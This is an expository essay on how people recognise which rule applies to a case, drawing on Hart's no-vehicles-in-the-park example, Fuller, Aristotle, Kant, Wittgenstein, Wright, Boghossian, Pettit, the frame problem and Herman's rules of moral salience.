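# How an agent recognises which rule applies: unconscious classification in moral and practical judgement

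## What has to happen before a rule can be applied?

A rule, or norm, is a general requirement, permission or prohibition that holds under certain conditions. Rules such as "keep your promises" and "no dogs on the beach" cover countless situations that nobody had in mind when making them. To act on a rule, or judge somebody else by it, a person therefore has to classify the particular case as a kind that the rule mentions, for example by taking a remark to be a promise or an animal to be a dog. People mostly do this quickly and without noticing, so it is easy to leave out of an account of moral or legal judgement. Philosophers have written about this step since Aristotle, and psychologists and computer scientists have more recently tried to work out what it consists of.

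The usual example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). Suppose an ordinary car, an electric scooter and an ambulance on call arrive at the gate.

### The car, the scooter and the ambulance

Nobody has to think about whether the car is a vehicle, but the rule can still fail to guide its driver. If she is late for an appointment and looking for a short cut, she may turn in at the gate without noticing that any rule applies to what she is doing.

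COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, discusses almost exactly this case. A visitor wonders whether a scooter counts as a vehicle, decides that the prohibition probably covers only things that might endanger passers-by, such as cars and motorcycles, and rides in. A police officer disagrees and fines him. A court could rule either way. The rider, officer and judge all have the rule in mind, and they could agree on every physical fact about the scooter. They disagree about how to classify it, that is, whether it is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule.

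In Hart's case, a rule bans vehicles from a park. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, and its driver knows the rule, but she also has a duty to reach her patient. The difficulty is settling which norm governs when several fit. Pierre Schlag's *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) lists the ambulance among the many variations lawyers have made on the case.

Noticing, classifying and settling priority are separate tasks. The contents list of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* divides them similarly, with headings for moral "uptake", for sorting out which considerations are most relevant and for modelling conflicts between them. But the border between classifying and settling priority is less firm than it looks in the park example. One lawyer might hold that an ambulance on call is not a "vehicle" under the rule, which turns the problem back into classification. Another might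 read an unwritten exception into the rule. A third might hold that both norms apply and that the duty to the patient takes priority.

Which description seems right depends partly on what we mean by a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* contrasts two readings of a principle against breaking promises. On the absolute reading, every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, whatever its redeeming features. On the contributory reading, breaking a promise counts against an act, but other facts may count in its favour. Several contributory principles can apply to the same act without contradiction, so the ambulance driver really is subject to two norms at once. Absolute principles leave less room for this, which pushes their defenders to add exceptions or narrow their definitions.

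### Aristotle's practical syllogism

The classic account of how a rule and a case combine is the practical syllogism. A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, and at the park gate it runs like this:

- Major premise: no vehicle may enter the park.
- Minor premise: this is a vehicle.
- Conclusion: this may not enter the park.

The major premise is the rule, and the minor premise is the statement that this case meets the rule's conditions. Once both are in place, drawing the conclusion is trivial. But the minor premise can't be deduced from the major one, so somebody has to supply it by looking at the case.

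Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, used the two premises to explain incontinence, his term for acting against one's own better judgement. He found it odd that a person could know he should not do something, have that knowledge before his mind, and do it anyway. Part of his solution is to distinguish a universal opinion from an opinion about particular facts, where "we come to something within the sphere of perception". A man may know that dry food is good for every man, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry, but still not know that this food is of that kind, or know it without exercising that knowledge. He is then like someone asleep or drunk, who has knowledge in a sense but cannot use it.

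A second example in the same chapter (Book VII, chapter 3) concerns sweet food. If everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this is sweet, then a person who is able to taste it and whom nothing prevents must do so at once. The conclusion is an action. But suppose he also holds a general opinion that he should not taste it. The thought "this is sweet" is the active one, it combines with "everything sweet is pleasant", and appetite leads him to taste the food. On a natural reading, he has correctly classified the food as sweet but has not brought it under the heading that his better judgement needed, so a true minor premise can still lead someone away from the right rule.

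In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle says that the mind "does not stop to consider at all an obvious minor premise". Someone who holds that walking is good for man, for example, does not dwell on the thought "I am a man". Aristotle adds that people do quickly what they do without reflection. Other examples in the book include every step of the reasoning, as when a person needs a covering, takes a coat to be a covering, concludes that he needs a coat and sets about making one.

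It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium*, the treatise offers a general theory of how animals move themselves from place to place, including by swimming and crawling, and has no special concern with human beings. *Practical syllogism in context* likewise places the syllogism within a biological explanation of animal action, outside logic. The remark is also ambiguous. The minor premise may be present in the person's mind but go unexamined, or, when the case is obvious enough, nothing in the person's mind may correspond to it at all. Much of the modern dispute is about which of these is true.

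### Core, penumbra and open texture

Hart devised the park rule to answer the American legal realists, jurists prominent in the 1930s who stressed how much rules leave to judges' choice. He thought they had generalised from hard cases. He argued that people can communicate only if a general word such as "vehicle" has some standard instances that nobody doubts. These instances make up the word's core of settled meaning. He called the debatable cases around this core a penumbra. They include bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, which share some features with the standard case but lack others.

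Hart wrote that in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule covers a case, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". The facts about a toy car do not determine whether it counts as a vehicle. Deduction cannot settle the question either, because it can start only once somebody has supplied the minor premise that the toy car is, or is not, a vehicle. Hart concluded that a good decision in such a case has to rest on some idea of what the law ought to be.

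Hart's observation that facts do not classify themselves applies to an ordinary car at the gate as much as to a toy one, but in 1958 he drew its consequences only for doubtful cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, he says that recognising a plain case seems "automatic" when the case is familiar, keeps recurring in similar contexts, and meets with general agreement. This explains when recognition is easy, but not how people do it. Lawyers cannot fill the gap with further rules of interpretation, because those rules contain general terms that themselves need interpreting, which starts a regress that has occupied philosophers since Wittgenstein.

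The same chapter explains why doubtful cases never run out. Legislators cannot foresee everything, and partly for that reason their aims are incomplete. When they excluded cars, buses and motorcycles, they decided that peace in the park matters more than driving through it, but they had not considered whether it also matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Whoever decides about the toy car, or the electric scooter, makes the rule's aim a bit more definite by asking whether the new thing resembles the plain case "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects.

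Hart called this liability to unforeseen doubt open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) records that William Kneale suggested it as the English version of Waismann's German phrase, which means roughly "the porosity of concepts". People often confuse open texture with vagueness, but Schauer (2008) separates the two in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. "After dark" is vague, and everyone knows in advance that dusk will be a doubtful case. Open texture is the possibility that even a precise term will become vague when something unexpected happens. For example, Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, and his contemporary J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that met every known test for being a goldfinch and then exploded.

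Ben-Yami, who traces the idea of open texture back to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann fails to separate questions about meaning from questions about what people know, and that he is wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. Whether or not Ben-Yami is right, nobody can write a checklist for "vehicle" and be sure that it will settle every future case.

### Fuller's truck

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) challenged Hart's view that the meaning of a rule's words settles the core cases. In his example, some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and other citizens who think it an eyesore appeal to the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belonged to the core or the penumbra. He thought that the meaning of "vehicle" could not settle this, and that one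 had to ask what the rule was for.

Fuller held that applying a rule against vehicles in a park depends on the rule's purpose, even when the vehicle is an ordinary car. In his view, an attendant can turn away a noisy car without asking what the rule is for only because every likely purpose gives the same result. Whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to protect people out for a stroll, the car has to go. That is why we know "without thinking" that the rule excludes it, and why the attendant seems to consult only the word "vehicle".

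Fuller's other example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and a pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law. He clearly thinks not, and suggests that "sleep" here might mean something like spreading oneself out to spend the night.

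Schauer finds the station a better example than the truck. A truck bolted to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle (though people do speak of "disabled vehicles"), and if so, the rule's wording no longer conflicts with good sense. The snoring passenger is clearly asleep, so in that case the conflict remains. Schauer's main objection is that Fuller's explanation undercuts his own case. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought the rule relevant. The truck is a problem for Hart only because it is a vehicle, in a sense that people grasp before they ask what the rule is for. Schauer argues that in most such cases the language is clear but the law gives a bad result, and officials then have to decide what to do about it.

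The New York case of *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) fits that description. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. Schauer points out that the majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the words of the statute required Elmer to inherit, but disagreed about whether he should get the property. That is decent evidence that trained people can separate a classification from a verdict. But these were judges writing considered opinions, so the case leaves open whether a park attendant with two seconds to decide does anything similar.

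Schauer reports that in 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could define the core of a rule by its purpose or its makers' intentions, rather than by its wording alone. The remaining disagreement between Hart and Fuller is partly over the empirical question of how much plain language determines actual decisions. Psychologists have since run experiments on how people apply rules in ways that contradict their wording.

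### What "unconscious" can mean

Hart calls easy classification "automatic", Fuller says it happens "without thinking", and Aristotle says the mind does not stop to consider. All three descriptions suggest that easy classification is unconscious. But "unconscious" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A step may be unconscious because the person does not experience it. For example, a parent can sleep through traffic but wake when the baby whimpers. Something distinguishes the whimper from the traffic while the parent is asleep and aware of neither.

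A person may also have the classifying thought but pay it no attention. A driver deep in conversation stops at a red light. If her passenger asks why, she can answer at once that the light was red. Fuller's noisy car and Aristotle's "I am a man" seem to be cases of this kind, since the person could notice the thought by looking for it.

In other cases the person cannot report the rule, however hard she tries. Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" wrong, but very few can state the rule they are following. Some psychologists think that moral rules work this way. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May 2014) describes a programme of experiments that tests which principles shape people's moral judgements, even if people cannot state those principles.

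The fourth sense is different in kind and applies to processes that philosophers of mind, following Daniel Dennett, call subpersonal. These go on in some part of a person's mind or brain, and are distinguished from what the person herself does or thinks. Someone reaching for a cup sees that it is close. Her visual system gets the distance partly by comparing the slightly different images in her two eyes. She does not make that comparison, and it would be silly to ask what her reasons for it were, whereas it is sensible to ask the driver why she stopped.

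The minor premise, like any premise, is something a person accepts and can reason from. A subpersonal process might cause an attendant to accept that the scooter is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the process could itself be her premise, or her reason for turning the scooter away. If she cannot explain how she classified the scooter, that shows only that the classification was unconscious in the third of the four senses.

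### Does classification come first?

On one view, the attendant forms the minor premise before reaching a verdict, by looking at the thing and knowing what "vehicle" means, and the verdict follows from it. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes this picture, in which a person with a clear verbal rule has only to recognise instances, "subsume" the facts under the rule's general terms and draw a simple syllogistic conclusion. Hart called the contrast behind it naïve because the picture fails in the penumbra of borderline cases, but he largely did not challenge it for plain cases.

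On a second view, classification and verdict shape each other. Fuller's judge decides what counts as sleeping partly by asking whom the law should punish. COHUBICOL makes a related claim about the scooter case, where the court's interpretation of the rule and its legal reasoning "mutually constitute each other". If people generally reason this way, the syllogism may still be a fair way to set out a finished decision, but it misdescribes how they reached it.

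The third view is that skilled agents need no separate classification. An experienced nurse sees that a patient needs to sit down and helps him to a chair without first placing him under any heading. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, a prominent position among philosophers is that nobody can codify the considerations relevant to moral reasoning. This position partly supports the third view, because without a rule whose conditions can be stated, it is hard to say what inference a minor premise would belong to. But someone could accept that no finite set of rules captures morality and still think that people classify acts as lies or betrayals before they condemn them.

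Asking people whether they noticed themselves classifying will not decide between these views. Someone who thinks there was no such step expects the attendant to have noticed nothing, but someone who believes that classification comes first can reply that she paid the step no attention or that it was subpersonal. A more telling test would be whether people classify the same scooter differently when the stakes of letting it in change.

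## Can there be a rule for applying rules?

An attendant who is unsure about electric scooters might ask the council what it means by "vehicle". Suppose the council replies that a vehicle is any powered machine for carrying people or goods. That settles the scooter, since she can see its motor. But then a child arrives in an electric toy car, and she has to decide whether giving one child a ride counts as "carrying people". She can ask the council again, but its answer will be another general statement, and she will have to decide whether it covers the thing in front of her.

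Immanuel Kant described this problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), well over a century before Wittgenstein took it up.

### Kant's argument

Kant separates understanding, the capacity for rules, from judgement, the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argues that rules can never do the work of judgement:

1. Applying a rule to a case requires a judgement that the case falls under it.
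2. Any general instruction for making that judgement would itself be a rule.
3. Somebody would have to apply that new rule to the case, which requires judgement again.
4. So nobody can do without judgement by learning more rules.

In Kant's view, logic cannot supply a rule for applying rules, because it deals only with the form of thoughts and ignores their content. He concludes that judgement is "a peculiar talent", which people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder, either because he lacks the talent to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule, or because he has not had enough practice with examples and real cases. Kant says that a lack of judgement is what we call stupidity, that it has no remedy, and that learned men often suffer from it.

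The argument looks sound as far as the fourth step, but the claim that nobody can teach judgement follows only if teaching consists of handing over rules. A medical student who looks at two hundred rashes beside a consultant who corrects her mistakes has surely learned something from a teacher. Kant more or less grants this when he says that examples sharpen the judgement, though he also worried that people come to lean on them, like a toddler on a walking frame, and never grasp the rule in its general form.

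Definitions are still useful despite the regress. The council's definition settled the case of the scooter because the attendant could recognise a motor without a definition of "motor". But she cannot have a definition for every word she relies on. Kant made an exception for a few very general concepts, such as cause, where he thought philosophy could specify in advance what falls under them, but "vehicle" and "promise" are not among these.

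### Wittgenstein's pupil

Wittgenstein's version, in the *Philosophical Investigations*, uses a rule that seems unambiguous. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012, thinking he is going on in the same way. The teacher can tell him to do after 1000 what he did before, but the pupil can misinterpret that explanation too, and any further one. Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox in section 201. If every action accords with the rule on some interpretation, then every action also conflicts with it on another, and "there would be neither accord nor conflict here".

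Appelqvist (2017), in *What Kind of Normativity is the Normativity of Grammar?*, treats Kant and Wittgenstein as sharing one problem, although Kant asked how a person tells that a case fits a rule and Wittgenstein seems to be asking what the rule means. Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to "add 2" shows why the two questions can be treated together. If the pupil doubts whether the rule calls for 1002 after 1000, he can describe this equally well as a doubt about the case or about the words of the rule.

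Wittgenstein thought the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. It arises only if grasping a rule always means interpreting it, by which he meant replacing one expression of the rule with another. He held that people can also grasp a rule in a way that shows in what they do from case to case. Dodd (2023) explains in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity* why this makes the pupil's case less mysterious. Most people never consider writing 1004, because their shared nature and training make 1002 count for them as going on in the same way. They can follow the rule without representing to themselves how to do it. Wittgenstein expresses this in section 219 as "I obey the rule blindly," a sentence philosophers have argued over ever since.

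Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss go further and hold that the regress led Wittgenstein to give up the idea that rules guide speakers, and to put practice in their place. Appelqvist replies that they confuse a rule with a formulation of it, which is a fixed string of words. A rule can have blurred edges, and people can learn it from examples alone and change it as they go along. So even if no formulation can end the regress, people may still be following a rule.

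### Castling and "red"

Crispin Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, works out more exactly what "blindly" could mean. He begins with a rule that people do not follow blindly, the one for castling in chess, a special move that shifts the king and a rook together. Slightly simplified, the reasoning goes like this:

- Rule: if neither the king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and no opposing piece attacks the king or those squares, then the player may castle.
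- Minor premise: in this game, all of those conditions hold.
- Conclusion: I may castle now.

Wright calls this the modus ponens model, after the inference from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". It is a modern version of Aristotle's practical syllogism. Wright thinks it fits every case in which a person works out what a rule requires and could cite the working as her reasons.

In castling, a person can know the minor premise without knowing the rule. Somebody who has never heard of castling can still see that the squares are empty and remember that the king has not moved. So when a player castles illegally, it makes sense to ask whether she has the rule wrong or has forgotten that her king moved earlier. An observer can always explain a mistake in the second way, so no single mistake proves that she misunderstands the rule. Nor does a perfect grasp of a rule ever guarantee a correct performance,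 since even a person continuing a number series in his head has to remember where he had got to.

Wright then tries the same model on the word "red":

- Rule: if a thing is ___, it is correct to call it "red".
- Minor premise: this thing is ___.
- Conclusion: it is correct to call this thing "red".

The blank needs a condition that a person could recognise before she has the concept of red. But Wright argues that only the concept of red itself will do. The minor premise is then "this thing is red", which is the classification the model was supposed to explain.

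A range of wavelengths seems the wrong way to fill the blank, because children learn to pick out red things without any concept of a wavelength, and even a physicist does not measure the light from a tomato before calling it red. A more natural suggestion is that the thing has a certain look. Wright agrees that "the way it looks" is a perfectly good answer to the question of why you think the tomato is red, but he does not see how the look could serve as a premise. There would have to be a rule that things with that look are red, and the person would have to recognise the look as the relevant one, which is the same task again.

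Wright considers one way out, proposed by John McDowell. On McDowell's view, experience already presents a tomato as red, so no rule has to connect the look with the word. Wright thinks that anyone who wants experience to supply reasons for such judgements has to hold something like this view, but he suspects that it only works if concepts somehow apply themselves.

The result for "red" also applies to castling. The player's minor premise contains the concepts of a king, a move and an empty square. She may define an empty square as one with no piece on it, but she then has to recognise a piece. At some point she applies a concept without first judging, in other terms, that its conditions hold. Wright therefore says that all rule-following involves basic cases, where the modus ponens model no longer fits and the person has no reasons of the kind it describes.

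Part of Wright's argument depends on a contested view of language. Wittgenstein criticised the idea that a child learning to speak is like a traveller in a strange country who already has a language and only needs to learn the local one. On his view, having a concept such as red consists mostly in being able to use the word. Wright admits that many philosophers of mind no longer feel obliged to accept this, but in a footnote he adds a point that seems stronger because it doesn't depend on that view. Even if the child has concepts before she has any words, she must still apply those concepts, and she cannot always do so by relying on other concepts.

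### Why blindness is not a feeling

Wright takes "blindly" to mean that in a basic case no earlier judgement informs what the person does, much as someone might find his way round an unfamiliar place without the information that sight would have given him. He accepts that such judgements often feel immediate, as when one looks at the tomato and is struck by its redness with no sense of having worked it out, but he denies that this is what the metaphor means. A sighted person makes immediate judgements about her surroundings all the time, and nobody would call her blind for that.

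A strong chess player can make a clever move in a second without spelling out her reasons, even to herself. Her move is as immediate as anyone's judgement that a tomato is red, but unlike that judgement, it rests on reasons she could give if she stopped to think. So the speed and ease of a classification are no evidence that it is blind in Wright's sense. Equally, a person could hesitate over a bluish red and still have no such reasons when she decides.

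This complicates the case of the driver who stops at a red light while deep in conversation. If she tells her passenger that the light was red and the passenger asks how she knew, she has no further premise to offer. She hasn't overlooked one, and more careful introspection wouldn't reveal one.

Wright does not think this makes her judgement irrational. Only a rational creature could make it, others can assess it as correct or careless, she is willing to take correction, and it can be her reason for doing something else. He writes that "The knowledge is the competence": she has no separate knowledge of what the rule for "red" requires that guides her ability in the way that knowing the castling rule guides a chess player.

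### Boghossian's email

Kant and Wright ask how a person reaches the minor premise. Paul Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, grants her that premise and finds another regress in how she gets from it to the action.

He starts by distinguishing following a rule from conforming to it, which means merely behaving as it requires. Suppose the rule is to answer any email that needs a reply as soon as it arrives. A man who replies at once only because he is bored conforms to the rule without following it. A man who is committed to the rule but fails to notice that a message needs a reply follows it without conforming to it. Conforming is also too easy to count as following, since any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules.

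Boghossian concludes that a person follows a rule only when it serves as her reason for acting. It is not enough, either, that we can use the rule to criticise what she does. He imagines Nora, who bets all her money on 36 at roulette because of a one-off hunch. We can call her belief irrational, but she was not following any rule. Similarly, if a scientist wired up a man's brain so that he answered his email like a zombie, the man would not be following the email rule, though his brain might be.

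How does a rule come to be somebody's reason? The obvious answer is that she intends to keep to it. Boghossian doubts that this covers every case. People regulate their conduct by moral rules, yet they find it hard to say whether those rules are about consequences, about duties or about some muddle of the two, and we normally expect people to know what they intend. One might reply that the intentions are tacit. But he thinks that there is a deeper problem, which he sets out as five claims that cannot all be true:

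1. People can follow rules.
2. Following a rule consists in acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule consists in being in a mental state, such as an intention, that has the general rule as its content.
4. Acting on such a state in a particular situation involves inferring what the rule calls for there.
5. Inferring involves following a rule.

The man in the email example intends to answer any such message at once. To act on this intention, he must think, "even if very fleetingly and not very consciously", that here is such a message, and infer that he should answer it. That inference follows a rule of its own, roughly that from "if C, do A" and "C" one may conclude "do A". If accepting this rule is also a matter of having an intention, he needs a further inference to act on that intention, and so on without end.

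Lewis Carroll told a similar story in 1895 about a tortoise who keeps asking for one more premise before he will accept a conclusion. Philosophers usually take Carroll's puzzle to be about what justifies our rules of inference. Boghossian's regress is about how anyone can reason by a rule at all, so it would arise even for somebody who reasoned by a bad rule.

A natural reply is that accepting a rule need not involve having it in mind, and that being disposed to act in the right way might be enough. Boghossian rejects this, largely for reasons that Saul Kripke gave in 1982. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so we cannot tell from their dispositions which rule they accept. Rules of inference also apply to sentences of any length, including sentences too long for anyone to understand in a lifetime, and people have no disposition to draw conclusions from those. Boghossian adds that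 accepting a rule is supposed to explain why somebody is disposed to draw a conclusion, which it could not do if it were that same disposition.

Boghossian cannot accept that nobody follows rules, since he reached this point by deductive inference. That leaves the fourth claim, which he had earlier called "virtually platitudinous". He suggests that we may have to treat it as a basic fact that a general rule can be somebody's reason for acting without any inference. This stops the regress by removing the step that started it. But it asserts that rules can guide us this way without explaining how, and Boghossian himself says it is not obvious that we can make sense of it.

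His regress is less of a problem for classification than his phrase "antinomy of pure reason" suggests. If the attendant recognises the scooter as a vehicle without inferring it from anything, the regress applies only to her next step, from "this is a vehicle" and "no vehicles" to turning the scooter away.

### Pettit's humanoids

Philip Pettit addresses the basic cases in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*. He asks how people can try to judge correctly whether something has a property they cannot define, such as being a game, a tool or crimson. To answer this, he imagines "humanoids", who are like us except that they do not yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to start.

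Animals can become sensitive to patterns. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food will peck at new ones, whatever their colour. Something in its brain picks out the triangles, but the pigeon does not consult or apply it. Kant's regress of rules for applying rules therefore doesn't arise, because the bird has no instruction to interpret. But Pettit does not think the pigeon is following a rule. Its brain represents triangles, but that representation is not available to the pigeon, which cannot turn its attention to triangularity and try to judge it correctly.

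The humanoids get further because they act together. To hunt one kind of animal as a group, they must each think of that kind and assume that the others have it in mind too. Suppose they call it a "tigroo". They are now trying to apply the word to a particular kind, but they can't yet apply it wrongly, because whatever inclines one of them to say "tigroo" also settles, as far as he is concerned, that the animal is one. If his companion disagrees, the two may simply walk away.

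Teaching changes this. A teacher and a learner assume that they are looking for the same pattern and that both can broadly detect it. When they disagree, they conclude that one has gone wrong and look for a cause, such as distance or poor eyesight, often by checking what most other people say. Each can now try to apply the word correctly, knowing that he may fail, and for Pettit this amounts to following a basic rule.

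Pettit's account also allows that people mostly classify things without trying. He compares this to a cowboy who strolls behind his cattle while they go the right way by themselves. The cowboy is still in control, because he would notice a stray and bring it back. Similarly, someone who takes a pepper for a tomato out of habit will stop and look properly when she bites into it. He counts her habitual judgements as rule-following because she is ready to correct them.

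Noticing a disagreement, recognising bad light and telling what the majority thinks are all classifications, and if the humanoids needed a rule for each, the regress would return. Pettit mentions a similar worry from the philosopher Alex Miller, who suggested that Pettit's account may presuppose the rule-following it is meant to explain. Pettit replies that the humanoids need not think any of this through. They are disposed to act as if they shared a pattern and as if disagreement meant error, and those assumptions are built into what they do.

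That seems a fair answer to Kant's regress, because the corrections are as blind as the responses they correct. It is much less clear that this answer would satisfy Boghossian. Pettit describes a set of dispositions that keep one another in check, and Boghossian denies that being disposed to do something can ever amount to accepting a rule that gives one a reason to do it. Pettit deliberately leaves that more general problem aside.

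### Conforming without consulting

The regress does refute the view that a person classifies everything by reasoning from what she already accepts. Each piece of reasoning would need a minor premise, which is itself a classification, so she could never begin. But she may still reason from a classification once she has it. The attendant can recognise the scooter as a vehicle without a further reason, then use "this is a vehicle" as a premise in an ordinary inference. The modus ponens model could therefore be right about how she reaches her verdict, though it cannot explain how she reaches every premise.

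It also leaves open what happens in her brain. Many cognitive scientists explain recognition by procedures that the brain carries out without the person's knowledge. A critic might object that this only moves the regress inside her head, because a brain that classifies scooters by a procedure would still need instructions for applying it. The cognitivist can reply that a mechanism can conform to a procedure without consulting it. A computer stores its program as a list of instructions, but it does not need another list explaining how to carry out each one, because its circuits respond to them in the right way.

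Boghossian thinks this helps very little. If the brain contains an explicit statement of the rule, it must unconsciously infer what the rule requires in this case, and the regress returns. If it doesn't, the cognitivist must appeal to dispositions again, with the same problems. The first half of this dilemma looks too quick, since a processor acts on explicit instructions without inferring anything from them. Boghossian could answer that the processor is then relying on dispositions, and this seems right. So the cognitivist avoids the regress, but still has to explain what makes it true that the mechanism is following one rule and not another.

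It is hard to say what makes a system follow one rule rather than another, even when the system is a pocket calculator. Suppose a calculator displays eight digits and adds correctly. Its answers fit addition, but they fit equally well with a rule that gives the same results up to 99,999,999 and different results above that. If a worn part makes it print 5 for 2 + 2, its physical workings alone do not settle whether it is adding badly or following a different rule perfectly. We say it is adding badly because we know what its makers wanted. We cannot say the same of the part of the brain that recognises vehicles, because nobody designed it. We can appeal to what evolution or learning shaped it to do, but it is disputed whether that picks out a single rule.

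Some philosophers conclude that a mechanism such as a calculator does not follow a rule at all. Appelqvist reports that Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker treat the ability to cite a rule as one's reason as a central test of following it, and no calculator can do this. Boghossian allows that the calculator follows the rule for addition in a weaker sense, because its programming explains its answers, although it has no reasons for them.

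The question of who is right about the word "follow" matters little to a psychologist. To explain why people classify some things more slowly than others, or why they make certain mistakes, she needs a procedure that the brain actually carries out and that predicts those results. The question matters more when someone asks the attendant to justify herself. Her visual system may have picked out the scooter by its wheels and motor, but those were her reasons only if she herself took them to count in favour of calling it a vehicle.

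The regress argument shows that some classifications must be basic, but not which ones. Wright's examples are colours, tastes and very simple series, which are very different from a vehicle under a by-law, let alone a betrayal. The same attendant might work through the electric scooter feature by feature but turn away a lorry without reasoning about what it is.

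## What makes one norm rather than another come to mind?

So far the attendant has had the park rule in mind and has only had to decide whether it covers the scooter. But she could also think of the scooter as something with a lithium battery, as somebody's property, or as a red object. Its rider may be a child who should be in school or a neighbour she has promised to telephone. Some of these descriptions make other norms relevant, about fire safety, truancy or promises, but most possible descriptions don't. She can't check them all, yet she usually thinks of a suitable norm within a second or two.

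### When to stop thinking

Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into the same difficulty, which they called the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for the technical puzzle of how a program that reasons in formal logic can represent what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved that version. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, uses the name for the wider problem of how a creature that knows a great deal and has very little time manages to use the knowledge that matters.

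Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first pulls out the wagon carrying the battery. It knows that the bomb is on the same wagon, but fails to work out that the bomb will come too. The designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore when the bomb goes off.

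An attendant who went through every norm she knew, dismissing them one by one as irrelevant, would be as stuck as the third robot. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) make the same point about planning in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, where they write that comparing every possible action with every norm "could quickly lead to computational explosion".

Jerry Fodor thought that nobody can escape the problem by deciding in advance where to look, because almost any fact can bear on almost any question. He also showed that features are easy to invent. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. A mind that kept track of such changes would have no time for anything else. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote his summary of the frame problem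 as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Sperber and Wilson regard this as the loosest and grandest version of the problem and warn against taking it too seriously, though they think Fodor's concerns are worth addressing. Their own relevance theory holds, roughly, that the mind tends to attend to whatever seems likely to affect its beliefs most for the least effort. On this theory, the attendant doesn't need a guarantee that she has thought of every norm that matters, and people do miss some, like the driver who turned in at the park gate looking for a short cut. But it is still unclear how a mind can estimate what is worth attending to before attending to it.

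The relevance problem is different from Kant's regress, which arises however much time a person has. Someone who could review every norm in an instant would not have the relevance problem, but would still need judgement to apply each norm.

Dennett doubts that people can learn much about this by introspection. When he makes a turkey sandwich at midnight, he doesn't notice himself considering whether the turkey is poisoned. But if somebody had told him it was, he would have left it alone. He infers that the mind must be using a great deal of information unconsciously. Similarly, if the scooter's rider had been bleeding, the attendant would have thought of first aid before the by-law.

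This is good evidence that she is sensitive to blood, but much weaker evidence that she checks each visitor for injuries and finds none, since a tripwire responds to intruders without inspecting the empty path. Dennett says that the process had better not consist of thousands of tests in a row, and he concedes that our only model of it is conscious deliberation.

### Herman's rules of moral salience

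Kantian ethics has its own version of the relevance problem. To test an action by Kant's categorical imperative, a person considers whether she could will that everyone act on her maxim. A maxim is the principle on which she proposes to act, roughly "in circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve E", so the test has to start from some description of the action. Suppose a man asks a friend for a loan that he knows he can't repay. His maxim fails the test if it is to make a false promise when he needs money, but it may well pass if he thinks of himself as saying a few words to a friend so that he can pay the rent.

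In *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, Barbara Herman (1985) argues that a Kantian agent needs some moral knowledge before he can use the categorical imperative to test a maxim. He has to recognise that he is about to make a false promise, and that such promises need examining. He also has to know when a test is needed, since people don't test their maxims for routine actions such as tying their shoes.

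Herman holds that people get this knowledge from what she calls rules of moral salience, which make morally relevant features of a situation stand out. People learn the rules as children, through moral education, and afterwards see their circumstances as already having moral features. They notice, for example, that a remark would deceive someone or that a stranger is in trouble. The rules are not themselves duties, and people still need the categorical imperative to determine what to do.

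Herman thinks some sets of such rules are better than others. She connects the rules with respect for persons as ends in themselves, which gives her a standard for criticising them. A man raised in a household where nobody minded whether the servants were in pain might reason faultlessly from everything he noticed, but on Herman's account we could still say that he had learned to notice the wrong things.

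These rules would restart Kant's regress if people had to consult them. To apply "pay attention when a remark would deceive somebody", the man would first have to recognise that this remark would deceive his friend, which was what he needed help with. Herman's best defence is that the rules shape what a person notices without his consulting them, just as English speakers say "a big red ball" without consulting a rule about the order of adjectives. Spotting a deceptive remark could then be one of Wright's basic cases.

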